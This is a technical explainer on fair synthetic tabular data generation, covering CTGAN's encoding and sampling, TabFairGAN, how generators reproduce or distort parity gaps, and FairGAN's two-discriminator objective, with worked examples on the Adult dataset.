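CTGAN encodes a number by its position within a peak. It fits a mixture of bell curves to each numerical column, using a method that also estimates how many curves the column needs. In the invented table, suppose 40% of incomes belong to a curve centred on $15,000 with a standard deviation of $4,000, and 60% to a curve centred on $55,000 with a standard deviation of $12,000. The farmer's $25,000 is 2.5 standard deviations from both centres. The lower curve is narrower and therefore taller, which makes it twice as likely to be the source. CTGAN picks a curve at random with these odds, notes which one it picked, and computes

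α = (value − centre) / (4 × standard deviation)

An income of $25,000 becomes 0.625 with the indicator (1, 0) if the encoder picks the lower curve, or −0.625 with the indicator (0, 1) if it picks the upper one. Both decode to $25,000. Ages in this table form a single peak at 40 with a standard deviation of 10, so 45 becomes 0.125 with the indicator (1).

The generator produces α with tanh, and the indicators and categories with Gumbel-softmax. Suppose it outputs an α of −0.25 for income and an indicator of (0.04, 0.96). The program chooses the upper curve and computes the income as $55,000 − 0.25 × $48,000 = $43,000.

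Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, every generated value lies within four standard deviations of a centre. In this example, no generated income could exceed $103,000 unless the mixture had another curve for high earners, but an income of −$1,000 would be possible. Ågren and Úbeda Sosa (2024), in *Hierarchical Conditional Tabular GAN for Multi-Tabular Synthetic Data Generation*, extended CTGAN to databases of linked tables and kept this encoding. On three databases, only 70% to 89% of the numbers their model generated fell between the minimum and maximum of the real data.

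### Log-frequency sampling and small groups

To handle rare categories, CTGAN gives the generator a conditional vector along with the noise. The vector has one entry for every category of every categorical column, and all entries are 0 except for a 1 at the category to be generated. If the first three entries stand for occupations, the third being farming, and the last two for male and female, the vector for farming is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The generator can still produce a different category, so its loss includes a penalty that grows as the probability of the specified category falls. The critic also receives the vector and compares the generated farmers with real farmers.

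The program picks a categorical column uniformly at random, then picks a category in that column with probability proportional to the logarithm of its frequency. If the table has 6,000 clerical workers, 3,900 salespeople and 100 farmers, the natural logarithms of these counts are 8.70, 8.27 and 4.61. When the program picks the occupation column, it therefore picks farmers 21% of the time, although they make up only 1% of the rows.

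The same applies to a small protected group. Women make up 33% of Adult's rows (16,192 women and 32,650 men) but would get 48% of the requests about sex. The effect on training is limited because Adult has nine categorical columns, counting the label, so only one request in nine is about sex. For a much smaller group, it could still determine whether the generator learns the group's characteristics.

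Log-frequency sampling does not make the group's outcomes any better. The generator learns the distribution of rows given the requested category, and CTGAN aims to match the real one. For sex, the full table then follows from

P(row) = Σ_k P(row | sex = k) · P(sex = k)

Suppose the bank from the earlier example had 1,000 male applicants and 100 female ones, with the same approval rates of 62% and 36%. About 40% of the requests that specified sex would be for women, but the real women shown to the critic in response would still have a 36% approval rate. A generator that learned this perfectly would reproduce the parity gap of 0.26. Asking it for equal numbers of men and women would not close the gap, because their approval rates would stay the same.

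More requests for women make the same 100 women appear more often in training but add no new data. Each request names only one category, so requesting women does not raise the share of them who are approved. Challagundla and colleagues note that CTGAN may struggle with patterns that depend on several categorical columns at once.

### Packing, and which parts of CTGAN matter

CTGAN also uses packing, a technique from *PacGAN* (2017). Its critic gives one score to ten records together, all real or all generated. This penalises a generator that produces near-identical records, because ten nearly identical farmers do not look real together even though each one might look real alone.

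Xu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of CTGAN one at a time and trained classifiers on the synthetic data each version generated. The table gives the change in the classifiers' average score on real test data, in percentage points.

| Change to CTGAN | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Min-max scaling instead of mode-specific normalization | −25.7 |
| Real frequencies instead of log frequencies for requests | −17.8 |
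| No requests at all | −36.5 |
| Original GAN loss, with packing | −5.2 |
| Original GAN loss, without packing | −6.5 |
| WGAN-GP loss, without packing | +1.75 |

The encoding and the requests mattered several times more than the loss. On a highly imbalanced dataset of credit-card transactions, using real frequencies reduced the F1 score to zero. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, on a scale from 0 to 1.) The WGAN-GP loss still improved results by 5 to 8 points over the original loss, and this evidence is more relevant to tables than the earlier evidence from images. Packing slightly helped the original loss but slightly hurt WGAN-GP.

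Across the real classification datasets, classifiers trained on CTGAN's output had an average F1 of 0.469, compared with 0.137 for medGAN and 0.743 for real data. TVAE, a variational autoencoder that Xu and colleagues built with the same encoding but no critic, scored higher than CTGAN, at 0.519. They still see a use for GANs because a GAN's generator never receives real records, which makes differential privacy easier to add.

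### TabFairGAN's quantile transform

TabFairGAN replaces the mixture of curves with a quantile transform, which encodes a number as the fraction of values in its column that are smaller. About 40% of people in the invented table earn less than $25,000, so the farmer's income becomes 0.40. Her age becomes 0.69. To decode a generated income of 0.60, the program looks up the income that 60% of people fall below, which is about $50,000.

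| Column | Record | FairGAN | CTGAN | TabFairGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 45 | 0, 1, 0 (band 30–49) | 0.125, 1 | 0.69 |
| Income | $25,000 | 0, 1, 0 (band $20,000–49,999) | 0.625, 1, 0 | 0.40 |
| Occupation | Farming | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sex | Female | Input to the generator | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Ranks spread the values evenly between 0 and 1 however many peaks the column has, and a single millionaire no longer compresses everyone else's values into a narrow range. But ranks discard the distances between values. Few people in this table earn between $25,000 and $35,000, so these incomes have almost the same code, while a small error in a code near 1 can change the income by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

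The generator produces the ranks of numerical values with ReLU units and the categories with Gumbel-softmax. Rajabi and Garibay use the WGAN-GP loss with four critic updates per generator update, but they don't condition the generator on a requested category, sample categories by log-frequency, or use packing. Rare categories therefore get no special treatment. A second training phase adds a fairness penalty.

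### Accuracy without fairness on Adult

Rajabi and Garibay also tested TabFairGAN without the fairness phase, against CTGAN and its predecessor TGAN. According to Ashrapov, in *Unified Framework for Tabular Data Generation*, TGAN fits five bell curves to every numerical column, generates the columns one after another, and adds noise to the real one-hot vectors so that they are no longer exact. Rajabi and Garibay trained each GAN three times on 90% of Adult and tested three kinds of classifier on the remaining real rows. These are the 2021 F1 scores:

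| Training data | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.488 |
| TabFairGAN | 0.544 | 0.239 | 0.405 |
| TGAN | 0.503 | 0.170 | 0.376 |
| CTGAN | 0.482 | 0.232 | 0.305 |

TabFairGAN had the highest F1 of the three GANs with every classifier. Its lead with the decision tree is the most convincing, because those scores varied little between runs. With the neural network, the standard deviations were above 0.10 for all three GANs, so that ranking means little. CTGAN had higher accuracy than TGAN with every classifier, but TGAN had the higher F1 with the decision tree and the neural network, which contradicts Rajabi and Garibay's statement that CTGAN beat TGAN in all cases.

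The classifiers were weak. Logistic regression trained on real data had an F1 of only 0.378, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported 0.66 for the same type of classifier on Adult. Because the baseline was so poor, the results support only the claim that TabFairGAN's simpler encoding was competitive with CTGAN's on one dataset.

### Fidelity by 2026

Newer generators achieve higher fidelity than CTGAN. Many of them are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into records in many small steps. Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, trained classifiers to distinguish synthetic rows from real ones on a range of datasets. A score of 0.5 means the classifiers could not tell them apart, and 1 means they always could. The average was 0.947 for CTGAN and 0.808 for the diffusion model TabDDPM. *TabSCM* (2026) reports a similar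 test on seven datasets, but on its scale higher scores are better. On Adult, CTGAN scored 0.622 and TabDDPM 0.955.

CTGAN can also get simple frequencies wrong. In *Hierarchical Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2026), CTGAN put about 8% of rows in the wrong category on average across Adult's categorical columns. Sampling every column independently, which destroys all relationships between columns, gave an error under 1%. An 8-point error in one group's outcome rate would be serious for fairness research, since Adult's parity gap is about 20 points. *TabFORGE* (2026) measured how much of the real data's variety each generator covers. On the Fish dataset, CTGAN scored 0.08, while a held-out sample of real rows scored 0.49.

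The difference in utility is smaller when there is enough data. Shrivastava measured utility on Adult with AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. With 10,000 training rows, CTGAN's data gave 0.878, TabDDPM's 0.888 and real data 0.909. With 200 rows, CTGAN fell to 0.536, barely better than guessing, while TabDDPM reached 0.834. The set-up may explain part of CTGAN's failure, because on most of the datasets the tuning chose batches larger than the 200-row training set.

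SMOTE, a much older method that creates new rows by interpolating between similar real ones, beat CTGAN at every size on Adult and ran in a fraction of a second. However, its rows stay close to real people's records. In Shrivastava's test of whether an attacker could tell who was in the training data, SMOTE scored 0.740 and CTGAN 0.504, where 0.5 is chance.

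## Why a GAN that matches its training data reproduces the bias in it

A GAN trained only to match a table will reproduce the table's parity gap, because the gap is part of the distribution it is trained to match. The choice of loss doesn't change this, since the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance are both zero only when the two distributions are identical. But real generators never match a table exactly, and their errors can shrink or widen the gap.

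### From the distribution to the gap

The parity gap depends only on the shares of rows with each of the four combinations of S and Y. A generator that matches the joint distribution of all the columns also matches these four shares. If it is trained on the bank's table, the parity gap in its synthetic data is therefore 0.26, apart from chance differences in a finite sample.

The classifier gap carries over as well. The rule a classifier learns depends on the relationship between X and Y in its training rows. If the synthetic table has the same relationship as the real one, a classifier with enough rows learns the same rule, which for the bank is to approve full-time applicants and refuse the rest. The effect of this rule on men and women depends on the share of each group that works full-time among the real applicants. No generator can change those shares, so the rule still approves 80%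 of the men and 40% of the women.

This applies to any generator designed to copy its training data faithfully, and a more faithful copy reproduces the gap more exactly. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) notes that the output of recent diffusion models such as TabDDPM also inherits whatever statistical bias the training data contained.

### What a small mismatch can do

Suppose the bank's generator copies 90% of the rows exactly but assigns sex at random, in the right proportions, in the other 10%. Men and women have the same approval rate among the randomised rows, so the data gap shrinks by a tenth, to 0.234.

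Now suppose the generator gets sex right but misses a rare pattern, and marks as refused the 12 part-time women whom officers approved. The women's approval rate falls from 36% to 24%, and the gap grows to 0.38, although only 6% of the rows are wrong.

The Wasserstein distance limits how large such errors can be. (The calculation that follows is our own, not a published result.) With one-hot coding, changing a label from approved to refused moves a row from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of √2. Changing the applicant's sex also costs √2, and any changes to other columns can only add to the distance. If the Wasserstein distance is ε, the best transport plan can therefore change the label or group of at most ε/√2 of the rows. The worst case for a group that makes up a share w of the table is that all these rows belong to it and all change label in the same direction. Its favourable rate is then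 wrong by

ε / (√2 · w)

In the example with the part-time women, ε is 0.06 × √2, or about 0.085, and w is 0.5. The formula gives 0.12, which is exactly how much the women's approval rate fell.

Because w is in the denominator, the same overall error can distort the favourable rate much more in a small group than in a large one. In a table of 10,000 people, an ε of 0.014 allows about 100 wrong labels. If they all fall in a group that makes up 50% of the table, they affect 100 of 5,000 people, and the group's favourable rate can be wrong by 2 percentage points. If they all fall in a group that makes up 5%, they affect 100 of 500, and the rate can be wrong by 20 points, as much as Adult's parity gap.

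Actual errors will usually be well below this limit, because much of ε comes from other columns and some wrong labels cancel out. But actual generators also have a much larger ε. CTGAN's average error of 8% in Adult's categorical columns implies an ε of at least 0.11. For a 5% group, the formula then gives a limit above 1, which doesn't constrain the error at all. Checking a small group's outcome rate therefore requires measuring it directly.

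### A plain GAN on Adult

Xu and Zhang trained an ordinary GAN on Adult, with medGAN's decoder and no fairness term, and generated five tables the size of the original. The data gap in these tables averaged 0.1798, about 90% of the 0.1989 gap in the real table. They then trained three kinds of classifier without the sex column and tested them on real people's records. They did the same with two naive attempts at a fair GAN, explained in the next part.

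| Training data | Data gap | Linear SVM, classifier gap | Kernel SVM, classifier gap | Decision tree, classifier gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.1989 | 0.1784 | 0.1788 | 0.1547 |
| Plain GAN | 0.1798 | 0.1712 | 0.1623 | 0.1640 |
| First naive model | 0.0025 | 0.1580 | 0.1602 | 0.1506 |
| Second naive model | 0.0062 | 0.1579 | 0.1603 | 0.1588 |

(SVM stands for support vector machine. The kernel version can separate the classes with a curved boundary.)

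Classifiers trained on the plain GAN's data were about as unfair as those trained on real data. The gap was slightly smaller for both support vector machines and slightly larger for the decision tree. The decision tree's increase of 0.0093 may be chance, since it is not much more than the standard deviation of 0.0077 across the synthetic tables.

On the GAN's own rows, the linear support vector machine had a gap of 0.1341, a reduction of a quarter, but most of this improvement disappeared on real people. Testing only on synthetic data would therefore have overstated how much the GAN reduced the gap. The GAN had probably blurred the link between sex and the other columns, as in the example where it assigns some sexes at random.

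### Why deleting or shuffling the protected attribute fails

The first naive remedy is the GAN from earlier that assigns sex at random, which cuts the link between sex and the other columns. This removes the gap on synthetic rows but leaves most of it on real ones.

The second naive model is more elaborate. Its generator receives S as an input and trains against two discriminators. One classifies records as real or generated, but does not receive S. The other tries to tell from X and Y whether a generated record belongs to a man or a woman, and the generator learns to make this impossible. (FairGAN has a similar design, but its first discriminator does receive S.)

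Xu and Zhang prove that at the optimum of the second model, both groups have the same distribution, the average of the real men's and the real women's. For the bank, this would give the following table for every 100 synthetic men, and an identical one for every 100 synthetic women:

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 40 | 20 |
| Part-time | 9 | 31 |

Despite its extra components, the second model has only shuffled the sex column. Both groups have an approval rate of 49%, so the data gap is zero, but two-thirds of full-time applicants still get approval, compared with fewer than a quarter of part-time ones. A classifier trained on this table learns the old rule, and its gap among the real applicants is again 0.40.

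The same thing happened on Adult, where both models had almost no data gap, but most of the classifier gap remained when the classifier was applied to real people. Both had matched the joint distribution of X and Y as closely as the plain GAN did, so the classifier could still learn the patterns that cause disparate impact.

Xu and Zhang also show the problem on an artificial table with one numerical column, with values around 1 for the advantaged group and around 3 for the disadvantaged group. Both naive models reproduced the two peaks, but spread each group across both. A value near 1 therefore gives no information about a person's group in the synthetic tables, while a person with that value in the original table almost certainly belongs to the advantaged group. Any classifier that uses the column will treat the groups in the original data differently.

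van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, build this lesson into a definition. They call a synthetic distribution fair if the best possible predictor trained on it satisfies the chosen fairness criterion on a specified population, which will usually be the real one. They refer to the best possible predictor because a publisher of synthetic data may not trust users to care about anything except performance.

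If a classifier never receives S, a generator can reduce the gap on real people only by changing the relationship between X and Y that the classifier learns. This makes the synthetic table a less faithful copy of the real data, so fair GANs have to trade fairness against realism.

### Bias copied from the data and bias added by the generator

The parity gap of a synthetic table is the gap in the real data plus any change caused by the generator's errors. For the plain GAN on Adult, the real data account for 0.1989 and the errors for −0.0191. A better generator or more training data should reduce the errors, but will also bring the gap closer to 0.1989. Reducing the part that comes from the real data requires a different remedy.

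*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies only whether replacing real data with synthetic data introduces larger errors for some groups than for others. For example, if training a classifier on synthetic instead of real data lowers its accuracy by one point for white people and three points for Black people, the disparity is two points. The paper calls this disparity "disparate impact", which is not the usual meaning of the term. By this definition, a perfect copy of the bank's table would have no disparate impact, even though its parity gap would still be 0.26.

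Errors might fall unequally on different groups for several reasons. A method may be too simple for the patterns in one group but not for those in another. A small group provides fewer records to learn from. The noise that protects privacy can obscure a small group's statistics more easily than a large group's.

To test these explanations, Andrey and colleagues made artificial tables with six yes-or-no columns and 40,000 rows. When they cut one group's share from 50% to 10%, every method that didn't add strong privacy noise reproduced that group less accurately than the other. Methods also reproduced a group less accurately if it had more complicated dependencies between its columns and they were too simple to represent them. They were generally least accurate for groups with both disadvantages.

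They then used nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, with about ten white people for every Black person. For each group, they measured how far the synthetic distribution of each pair of columns was from the real one. The average error was roughly two to four times as large for Black people as for white people. For example, a method called AIM, run without privacy noise, had an average error of 3.2% for white men and 12.0% for Black men. Training a separate model for each group reduced these errors to 1.6% and 3.0%. Separate models helped much less under strong privacy protection.

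The effect on classifiers was smaller and less consistent. With AIM's data and a single model for everyone, AUROC fell by 0.7 points for white men and 1.3 points for Black men. With a simpler method, AUROC fell more for white women than for Black men. So a less accurate copy of a group's records does not always lead to worse predictions for that group.

All the methods in these experiments were graphical models, which explicitly represent the dependencies between columns. Andrey and colleagues expect the same causes to matter for deep generative models such as GANs, but they did not test any.

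### How GANs lose small groups

The most extreme error is to stop generating a group, which is a form of mode collapse. Overall measures of fidelity may barely change when this happens. If a generator turned every member of a 5% group into a member of the majority and copied everything else perfectly, the Wasserstein distance would be only 0.05 × √2, or 0.07, which is less than the 0.11 implied by CTGAN's average error in a single column of Adult. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, lists this as the typical way in which GANs fail subgroups, with minority patterns disappearing while aggregate metrics still look good. It adds that diffusion models do not guarantee coverage of minorities either.

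*MedEqualizer* (Salarian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well three GANs preserved the make-up of MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. It grouped patients by age, race, sex and whether they died, and compared each subgroup's share of the synthetic table with its share of the real one. It classed a subgroup as highly underrepresented if the synthetic share was less than 80% of the real share, highly overrepresented if it was more than 125%, and equitably represented if it was within about 10% of the real share.

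| GAN | Highly underrepresented | Equitably represented | Highly overrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| medGAN | 25 | 31 | 17 |
| HealthGAN | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| CTGAN | 21 | 22 | 32 |

CTGAN had the fewest equitably represented subgroups, even though it samples rare categories more often during training. This is possibly because it conditions on one category at a time, which doesn't specifically help it represent combinations of categories. It produced far too many Black men who died and too few white patients who survived. It therefore changed the groups' death rates as well as their sizes, but we can't tell from these counts alone whether the gap between the death rates widened.

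Some of the deviations are probably due to chance. Even with a perfect generator, the size of a subgroup with 50 real patients would vary by about 14% (one standard deviation) in a random sample as large as the real table. Salarian and colleagues do not subtract this variation, so the counts overstate how much the GANs got wrong.

To remedy this, they added synthetic patients to every combination of age, race and sex with fewer than 150 real patients, and trained the GAN on the enlarged table. This reduced the number of highly underrepresented subgroups from 25 to 12 for medGAN, from 24 to 13 for HealthGAN and from 21 to 16 for CTGAN. They did not test whether classifiers became fairer.

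A generator can also be repaired after training. Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, look for categories that occur in the real table but never in the synthetic one. They copy the generator, freeze the copy's lower layers, and train its upper layers on real rows with the missing category. They then add the copy's output to the synthetic table. They combined this with a filter that replaces synthetic rows too close to real people's records, and tested the combination on CTGAN and TVAE. The error in category frequencies fell by up to 36%, while classifiers' performance stayed within about 1% of its previous level. Because the method looks only for missing categories, it would not detect a category that is present with the wrong outcome rate.

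### Private generators and small groups

Differential privacy limits each person's influence, which makes it harder to learn about groups with few people. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested three private generators on Adult and on hospital records from Texas. To isolate the generators' own errors, they first removed the link between sex and the label by selecting rows so that exactly half of each sex had the favourable label. They then varied the minority sex's share of the table from 50% down to 1%, and the privacy budget from very strict to unlimited.

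The generators had opposite effects on group sizes:

- **PrivBayes**, a graphical model, made the groups more equal. It adds noise to counts of people and sets negative results to zero. Noise can therefore raise a count of 3 to 13 but can lower it only to 0, so small counts rise on average. This is the "Robin Hood" effect.
- **PATE-GAN** made the groups less equal, the "Matthew" effect. It trains several discriminators on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes. When the minority sex made up less than 10% of Adult, PATE-GAN hardly generated it at all, except with the strictest budget.
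- **DP-WGAN**, a Wasserstein GAN that adds noise to the gradients of its critic, preserved the minority's share best, as long as the budget was not very strict.

PATE-GAN's failure was only partly due to noise. When Ganev and colleagues removed 90% of the eights from a set of handwritten digit images and trained PATE-GAN on the remaining images without privacy protection, it generated no eights.

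Correct group sizes were not enough for good predictions. Classifiers trained on synthetic data generally lost more accuracy on the minority sex than on the majority, whether the generator had made the minority larger or smaller. The extra rows that PrivBayes produces for a small group add no new information about that group.

PATE-GAN also provides the clearest case of added bias. The selected training data had no link between sex and the label, but PATE-GAN's output had one under strict privacy budgets. Ganev and colleagues measured the strength of this link but did not report which sex it favoured. DP-WGAN came closest to keeping sex and the label independent, but it did worst on Adult when the researchers divided people by age, sex and race together.

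### Training on synthetic data repeatedly

Errors can accumulate if people train new generators on the output of old ones. Even a perfect generator would not prevent this, because each generation learns from a finite sample. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a table of 200 people, and ten generators in a row each learn the previous table perfectly and draw 200 new rows from it. The group's share still averages 5% across runs, but its standard deviation after ten rounds is also about 5 percentage points. In many runs the group becomes much smaller, or vanishes and cannot return. With 20,000 rows, the standard deviation would be only 0.5 points.

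Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested repeated training on four image datasets, two of coloured digits and two of faces. Each generator learned from the previous generator's output, and each classifier learned from labels predicted by the previous classifier. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs divided by gender, the minority group's share fell to zero within ten generations.

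Which group would dominate was hard to predict. On one digit dataset, the images converged on a shape like an 8, which belonged to the favourable class, while the two groups stayed roughly equal. On the other digit dataset, the majority group with the favourable label came to make up 60% of the output. On FairFace, the second set of faces, the images deteriorated but the groups stayed balanced. These experiments did not include tables, so they show what can happen but not the rate at which a tabular GAN would lose a minority.

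Wyllie and colleagues also found that scoring a classifier against another model's labels can mislead, much as testing it on synthetic rows can. When they scored each classifier in a chain against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was close to 100% and fairness close to perfect. Against the original data, accuracy on the digits had fallen by 10 to 15 points over 40 generations, and the gaps between groups had grown.

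Repeatedly training models on earlier models' output does not necessarily amplify bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (2023) found that the amount of amplification depended closely on whether that output behaved like samples from the training distribution. A generator that exaggerates common patterns does not meet this condition, and its exaggerations can compound.

Standard quality measures may not reveal growing disparities in time. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that language models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies showed growing demographic disparities even as they got better at predicting text. The most practical safeguard is to keep real records in the training data. When Wyllie and colleagues made half of each generation's data real, the images deteriorated much more slowly.

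## FairGAN: a second discriminator that guesses the protected attribute

FairGAN is a GAN with two discriminators. One tries to tell generated records from real ones, as in any GAN. The other guesses whether a generated record belongs to the advantaged or the disadvantaged group, and the generator learns to make this guess fail. Xu and Zhang designed FairGAN to produce tables that stay close to the real data without revealing the protected attribute through the other columns, including the label. In their experiment on Adult, replacing real training data with FairGAN's output cut the classifier gap on real people by half to three-quarters. But the results varied a lot between synthetic tables, and the theory behind FairGAN does not explain the reduction.

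### One generator and two discriminators

The generator receives noise z and a value s of the protected attribute, drawn in the same proportions as in the real table. It uses medGAN's decoder to output the other columns x̂ and a label ŷ, which together with s form the synthetic record.

The discriminator D1 receives complete records, including s, and estimates the probability that a record is real. The discriminator D2 receives only generated records, without s, and estimates the probability that s = 1. The three networks train on

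V = V1 + λ · V2

V1 = E[log D1(x, y, s)] + E[log(1 − D1(x̂, ŷ, s))]

V2 = E[log D2(x̂, ŷ) | s = 1] + E[log(1 − D2(x̂, ŷ)) | s = 0]

Training adjusts both discriminators to raise V and the generator to lower it. V1 is the objective of the original GAN. V2 has the same form, but compares generated records of men with generated records of women instead of real records with generated ones. The fairness weight λ sets how much V2 contributes to V.

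Suppose the generator has copied the bank's table exactly, so that 56% of the men and 24% of the women work full-time and have an approved loan. For such a record, the best D2 outputs 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. For a part-time applicant with a refusal, it outputs 0.14/(0.14 + 0.48) = 0.23. The gradient from D2 therefore pushes the generator to produce fewer approved full-time men and more approved full-time women. The gradient from D1 pushes in the opposite direction, because D1 receives s and can learn how common such men and women are in the real table. In the second naive model, the discriminator that judges realism does not receive s, so its gradient has no such effect.

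### Training in stages

Once the autoencoder is trained, the generator and D1 train for 2,000 epochs without any fairness term, which gives an ordinary GAN that takes sex as an input. In the last 2,000 epochs D2 joins in, and each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of real records.
2. Draw a batch of noise and values of s, and generate a record from each pair.
3. Adjust D1 to tell the two batches apart better.
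4. Adjust the generator and the decoder to lower log(1 − D1) on the generated batch.
5. Generate one new batch of men and one of women, of equal size.
6. Adjust D2 to tell the men from the women better.
7. Adjust the generator and the decoder to make D2 worse at this, with the step scaled by λ.

The decoder has to keep training because it learned to reconstruct records from the biased table, so it could put the bias back into the generator's output. The generator has two hidden layers of 128 units each, and each discriminator has two hidden layers, with 256 and 128 units. All the networks train with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001.

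Step 5 uses equal batches, so women count as much as men in V2 even if the table has far fewer women. In V1, each group counts in proportion to its size.

### The objective as two divergences

As with the original GAN, one can hold the generator fixed and put the best possible discriminators into V. The best D1 gives V1 = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(real, generated), where both distributions cover X, Y and S. The best D2 gives V2 = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(generated men, generated women), where both cover only X and Y. Adding V1 and λ · V2 gives

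V = −(1 + λ) log 4 + 2 · JSD(real, generated) + 2λ · JSD(generated men, generated women)

The longer version of Xu and Zhang's paper incorrectly gives the constant as −(2 + λ) log 4. The published conference version omits the theorem, so it doesn't correct the mistake. The error doesn't affect training, since the constant doesn't depend on the generator.

The first divergence is zero only if the generated men match the real men and the generated women match the real women. The second is zero only if the generated men and women match each other. Both can therefore be zero only if the real men and women already have the same distribution, in which case there is no bias to remove. On a biased table, the generator has to trade one divergence against the other, and λ sets the balance. Xu and Zhang say that a global optimum still exists because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is convex. That is true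 of distributions, but it does not guarantee that training networks will find the optimum.

### A worked example with the label alone

We can calculate the compromise that a given λ produces when the table has only the columns S and Y. (This is our own calculation, not a published result.) The groups make up shares w1 and w0 of the table. Their favourable rates in the real data are p1 and p0, with a gap of g = p1 − p0. The generator produces rates q1 and q0, with a gap of h = q1 − q0.

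For two nearby rates a and b with midpoint m, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about (a − b)²/(8m(1 − m)). If all four rates are fairly close together, the denominators are nearly equal and drop out, so the generator minimises

w1(p1 − q1)² + w0(p0 − q0)² + λ(q1 − q0)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives q1 = p1 − λh/w1 and q0 = p0 + λh/w0. Subtracting one from the other, and using w1 + w0 = 1, gives

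h = g / (1 + λ/(w1 · w0))

In the bank's table, each group has a share of 0.5 and the gap is 0.26, so setting λ = 1 reduces it to 0.26/5 = 0.052. The approval rate falls from 62% to 51.6% for men and rises from 36% to 46.4% for women.

In Adult, men make up 67.5% of the complete rows and the gap is 0.1989.

| λ | Remaining gap in Adult by the formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.199 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.036 |
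| 2 | 0.020 |

The approximation needs checking because Adult's rates, 31.2% for men and 11.4% for women, are not very close together. Minimising the exact divergences numerically at λ = 1 gives rates of 25.3% for men and 21.5% for women, a gap of 0.038 instead of the approximate 0.036.

No finite λ removes the gap. The smaller group also changes more, because changing its records raises V1 less. In Adult, the women's rate rises by 10 percentage points while the men's falls by 6. If the disadvantaged group made up 5% of a table, λ = 1 would shrink the gap by a factor of 22, almost entirely by changing that group's outcomes. This matters when choosing λ for a user who needs an accurate description of a minority.

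### Results on Adult

Xu and Zhang set λ to 1 and generated five synthetic tables, each as large as Adult. The data gap averaged 0.0411 (standard deviation 0.0295), compared with 0.1989 in the real table and 0.1798 for a plain GAN. The average is close to the formula's 0.036, but with such a large spread the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

They then trained classifiers without the sex column and tested them on real records:

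| Classifier | Training data | Classifier gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Real | 0.1784 | 0.8469 |
| | Plain GAN | 0.1712 ± 0.0062 | 0.8363 |
| | FairGAN | 0.0461 ± 0.0424 | 0.8217 |
| Kernel SVM | Real | 0.1788 | 0.8433 |
| | Plain GAN | 0.1623 ± 0.0050 | 0.8342 |
| | FairGAN | 0.0526 ± 0.0353 | 0.8178 |
| Decision tree | Real | 0.1547 | 0.8240 |
| | Plain GAN | 0.1640 ± 0.0077 | 0.8190 |
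| | FairGAN | 0.0754 ± 0.0641 | 0.8044 |

(The conference version gives the first accuracy as 0.8649. Two digits have probably been swapped, since 0.8469 is much closer to the accuracy of the other classifiers.)

With the linear support vector machine, FairGAN removed about three-quarters of the gap and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, roughly a quarter of the classifier's advantage over predicting a low income for everyone. A crude alternative is to take the classifier trained on real data and override its prediction with "low income" for a random 27% of people. Accuracy then falls to 0.822, the same as with FairGAN, but the gap falls only to 0.131. FairGAN reduces the gap far more, so its improvement doesn't come just from predicting high incomes less often at random.

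Raising λ from 0 to 2 steadily reduced both the data gap and the linear classifier's gap. It also slightly reduced accuracy and the synthetic table's similarity to the real one.

The main reason for caution is how much the gap varies across the five tables. For the linear support vector machine, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the average gap, and with so few tables a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about zero to 0.10. Drawing a finite number of rows explains little of this variation. In a table the size of Adult, it would give the data gap a standard deviation of about 0.004, and FairGAN's was 0.0295. The rest presumably comes from differences between trained generators. Someone who trains FairGAN once could therefore get a gap of 0.01 or 0.09, and would have to test on real records to know which.

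All the results also come from a single dataset with one protected attribute, and the plain GAN trained for only half as many epochs as FairGAN. Xu and Zhang did not compare FairGAN with older ways of correcting a biased table, arguing that these either fail to remove disparate impact or work only on numerical columns.

### How much X still reveals

Xu and Zhang used a linear support vector machine to predict sex from the other columns. Its balanced error rate was 0.1538 on the real data and 0.3862 on FairGAN's synthetic data. Sex is therefore much harder to predict from the synthetic data, but the error rate is still well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

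The balanced error rate can also be converted into a parity gap. Suppose a bank approved everyone whom this support vector machine classified as a man. Its approval rates for men and women would differ by 1 minus twice the balanced error rate, which is 0.69 on the real table and 0.23 on FairGAN's. So even on FairGAN's synthetic rows, a rule that never uses sex can have a gap of at least 0.23. Whether a classifier trained to predict income comes near this depends on which columns it uses.

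A more flexible classifier might well get below 0.3862, because a linear one misses any information about sex that lies in combinations of columns, such as an occupation typical of men only at certain ages. D2 is a neural network and can detect such combinations, but it trains together with the generator, which is therefore only trained against the current version of D2. Training a new network from scratch on the finished table would be a stricter test, but Xu and Zhang do not report one.

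### Does independence make a classifier fair on real people?

Xu and Zhang argue that once the generated X has no correlation with sex, a classifier trained on it can achieve parity on real people. But the classifier will be applied to the real X, which still reveals sex. A rule that approves only husbands would have no gap on the synthetic rows, as with the table that assigns sex by coin toss, but it would approve a large share of real men and practically no real women. FairGAN has no component that converts a real applicant's data into a "fair" version before classification.

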